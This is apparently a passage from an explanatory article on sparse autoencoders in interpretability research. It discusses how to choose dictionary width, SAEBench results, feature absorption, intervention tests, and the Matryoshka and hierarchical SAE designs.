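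The table shows what happened as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. It lists Matryoshka SAEs separately because they train dictionaries of several sizes together.

| Test | Most designs | Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | better | better |
| Absorption | worse | slightly worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | worse | generally better |
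| Sparse probing | little difference | little difference |

For most designs, no width was best at everything. A researcher who wants an accurate reconstruction should choose a wide dictionary, while one who wants to remove a concept by switching off a few latents may do better with a narrow one. On sparse probing, all the SAEs clearly beat the raw coordinates of the activation vector, which scored 0.65, but the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range.

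Karvonen and colleagues found that most SAE designs got worse at removing concepts as width increased, even when they varied the number of latents removed. This suggests that the decline doesn't happen only because 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. The researchers suspect that feature splitting and absorption cause it. If a wide dictionary has many latents that each carry a little information about gender, removing a few of them leaves the rest of that information in place.

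The comparison may be somewhat unfair to wide SAEs, because every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens, or about 120,000 tokens per latent at the smallest width and 7,600 at the largest. But Matryoshka SAEs had the same data and generally got better at removing concepts as they got wider, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

The best sparsity level also depended on the task. SAEs with few active latents were often easier to interpret, but scores on some tests of whether latents separate concepts were best with more than 400 active. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

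Averaging the scores would make the choice of width depend on the weights. If widening a dictionary raises one score by 0.04 and lowers another by 0.06, the wider dictionary has the higher average only if the first score gets more than 60% of the weight. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine their scores.

People supplied the labels for the probing tasks, as they did for the irises. Karvonen and colleagues note that such tests examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents. They also report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a researcher who cares only about one of those tasks may not need a dictionary at all.

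### An intermediate width for brain scans

Researchers who apply SAEs often choose a width by judgement. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) studied networks that mark tumours on brain scans. They compared SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, and chose the middle width. The smallest SAE had broad latents that were hard to interpret. In the largest, features split further and a much higher share of latents were never active.

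Their criterion balanced reconstruction, the share of latents in use, and ease of interpretation. They then used the dictionary to correct the networks' mistakes. By adjusting selected latents, they raised the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 39.4% to 74.2% for the tissue class where performance had dropped most when they moved a network to a different group of patients.

That large improvement shows that a factor of 16 was good enough for correcting mistakes, but not that it was better than 8 or 32, because they had chosen the width by other measures.

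### Changing a latent and watching the network

Ahmed and colleagues could make these corrections because they had the network as well as its activations. A researcher with a network can change the weight of a latent, put the altered vector back, and run the later layers to see what happens. This provides outside information that doesn't depend on anyone's labels for the latents. An analyst who has only a table of measurements usually can't change one and see what would have happened.

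SAEBench includes a test of this kind called RAVEL. Suppose the network correctly completes sentences about which country Paris is in and which language its people speak. The researchers copy the values of some latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The intervention succeeds if the network then completes the country sentence with "Japan" but still completes the language sentence with "French". The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same.

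A good score shows that the dictionary separates countries from languages, but it doesn't show that any single latent is the right size. The procedure learns which latents to copy and may copy several, so a group of narrow latents can replace one broad latent. The researchers also choose which facts to test, which for cities are the country, the continent and the language. Testing for neighbourhoods would require finer distinctions.

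Steering, in which the researcher raises or lowers a latent's weight, can mislead for a related reason. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few important latents may be enough to alter the network's behaviour even when a concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

That is why the test of spurious correlation removal sets latents to zero, which allows a direct comparison between widths. But it measures the effect on a separate classifier, without running the network's later layers. It therefore shows that wide dictionaries spread some information over more latents, but not which latents correspond to units the network uses. Measuring loss recovered does involve running the later layers, and wide dictionaries score better on it. But it replaces the whole activation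 vector at once, so it can't show whether individual latents are too broad or too narrow.

In principle, interventions could support both a broad latent and a narrow one. Suppose a later layer has one neuron that reads the "dog" direction and makes "bark" more likely, and another that reads the "labrador" direction and makes "retriever" more likely. Removing the "dog" part from a labrador's vector would affect the first neuron, and removing the "labrador" part would affect the second. Each part then has its own role, so there is no reason to choose between them. Bricken and colleagues found something similar with "the" in mathematical prose, where the general latent and a more specific one made different words more likely.

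Interventions can also test whether a network uses a combination as a unit. Suppose "blue" and "square" are both present with strength 1, and a later neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{blue}+\text{square}-1.5).$$

Its output for a blue square is 0.5. Removing "blue", "square" or both lowers the output to 0, so the two separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. If two neurons read the colour and the shape separately, the separate effects would add up to exactly the joint effect. This kind of experiment could therefore distinguish a network that uses "blue square" as a unit from one that uses only its parts.

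Even then, we would have to decide which layer the unit belongs to. The activation vector in this example contains only a colour and a shape, and the combination first appears in the neuron in the later layer. One researcher could count two features in the earlier layer and a third in the later one. Another could count "blue square" as a feature of the earlier layer because of how the network uses it.

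A missing effect is also hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues left interventions out of their absorption test because, in later layers, changing the latents on a word no longer affects the spelling task. By then the network has moved the information to the end of the text. A latent may therefore represent something the network used even if changing it has no effect.

### Nested dictionaries

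If a network uses both broad and narrow features, a researcher may want a dictionary that contains both. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several initial stretches of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. Write $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents. The loss is

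$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2$$

plus a small term of a kind that other SAEs also use. For Gemma 2 2B, the list of sizes $\mathcal M$ was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, so they do best to represent things that are useful in many texts. The last 34,816 contribute only to the full reconstruction and can be more specialised.

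A dictionary of two latents shows why this discourages absorption. In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, with both directions at strength 1, suppose that one dog in ten is a labrador and that the sizes are 1 and 2. If the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", the two together reconstruct everything. The first alone misses only the "labrador" part of labradors, so its average squared error is 0.1.

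With absorption, the two latents together also reconstruct everything, but the first is inactive on labradors, so using it alone gives an error of 0.2. The nested loss is therefore lower when the general latent stays active on all dogs.

The nested loss isn't lowest at exactly the true directions, though. It falls slightly further, to about 0.094, if the first latent tilts 3 degrees towards "labrador", because the loss on labradors then falls by more than the loss on other dogs rises. If half the dogs were labradors, the loss would be lowest at a tilt of 22.5 degrees. So the general latent can be noticeably wrong when one of its special cases is very common.

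Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on synthetic data with nested features. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only small errors, while an ordinary SAE of the correct width switched off parent latents when their children were active. On a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for such names as well as the general one for female words.

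On Gemma 2 2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary SAEs. Both kinds fix only the average number of active latents. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with about 40 active at a time.

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell sharply with little loss of accuracy at the same width, which is good evidence that much of the trouble with wide dictionaries comes from the training objective. But on a model that had learned to play chess, where researchers know the board position at each move, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs at recovering the board. Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage in removing spurious correlations on the small model Pythia 160M, perhaps because that model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

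A Matryoshka SAE, like a meta-SAE, would learn what similar specific features share even if the network had no general feature, so a general latent isn't evidence of one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also doesn't guarantee that the same latents will return in another run or at another sparsity level.

The researcher also has to choose the list of sizes. An ordinary SAE is the special case with one size. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten. With three sizes, the SAE recovered more of the network's loss than with five but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but did much worse on loss recovered and interpretability. Drawing the sizes at random during training gave similar or slightly worse results. Giving larger sizes more weight in the loss improved the network's predictions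 from the reconstruction but increased absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues say the exact number of sizes isn't critical, and their results support this insofar as three, five and ten sizes all gave usable dictionaries. One training run can replace a separate run for each width, although it takes about 50% longer than an ordinary run. The researcher no longer has to choose a single granularity, but her list of sizes and her weights still influence which levels she finds.

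### A small dictionary for each latent

In a Matryoshka SAE, nothing specifies which general latent a narrow one belongs to, and either can be active without the other. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the family tree into the dictionary. Each general latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and can activate just one of its own latents. The reconstruction is

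$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(z_j d_j+U_j\,s_j(V_j x)\big).$$

Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the weight and direction of general latent j. The matrix $V_j$ maps the activation vector to a space of four or eight dimensions, where the small SAE $s_j$ works, and $U_j$ maps the result back. The dictionary would represent a corgi as the "dog" direction plus a correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In one trained dictionary, a latent for marriage had more specific latents for divorce and engagement.

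Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of general latents, and absorption rose more slowly with width. The better reconstruction is partly expected, because 32 active general latents allow up to 32 specific latents to be active too.

Comparing languages is more informative. The researchers translated sentences and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version, counting those that appeared in only one of the two. For English and French, the average was 8.4 out of a possible 16 with the tree-structured SAE and 9.8 with an ordinary one. The tree-structured SAE also had a lower average for the other five language pairs. This suggests that its general latents depend somewhat less on language.

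The design avoids one weakness of a dendrogram by letting an input belong to several branches. A blue square can activate a general latent for blue and another for squares. But each specific latent still has only one parent, so if labradors belong under both "dog" and "words that start with L", the dictionary needs a separate latent for them in each place.

The user also sets the number of general latents and the number of specific latents under each, which is the same for every general latent and was 16 or 64 in these experiments. With 16, a general latent for days of the week would have nine more than it needs, while one for dogs would have far too few to cover every breed.

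### Usefulness and truth

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width that suits the task, and the SAEBench results give them some support, since no width was best for every task. Someone who believes in true features could answer that a true width may still exist, just as a city has a definite number of houses even though a road map and a street plan of it are useful for different journeys.

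This answer is persuasive for tests based on people's labels, because a dictionary might detect professions very well through distinctions that the network hardly uses. The poor scores of wide dictionaries are also weak evidence against true features, since absorption would explain them even if the network had a definite list of features.

The answer is weaker for tests that involve the network's own behaviour. If a researcher uses a dictionary to predict what will happen when she changes a latent, and the prediction is correct, the dictionary's usefulness is evidence about how the network works, although dictionaries of several widths may pass the same test.

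Choosing by task also has a practical limit, because the researcher must know the task beforehand. No benchmark would have tested for the third base64 latent that puzzled Bricken and colleagues, so a width chosen by benchmark scores might have been too narrow to show it. Similarly, someone searching a network for behaviour that nobody suspects has no labelled examples with which to compare widths.
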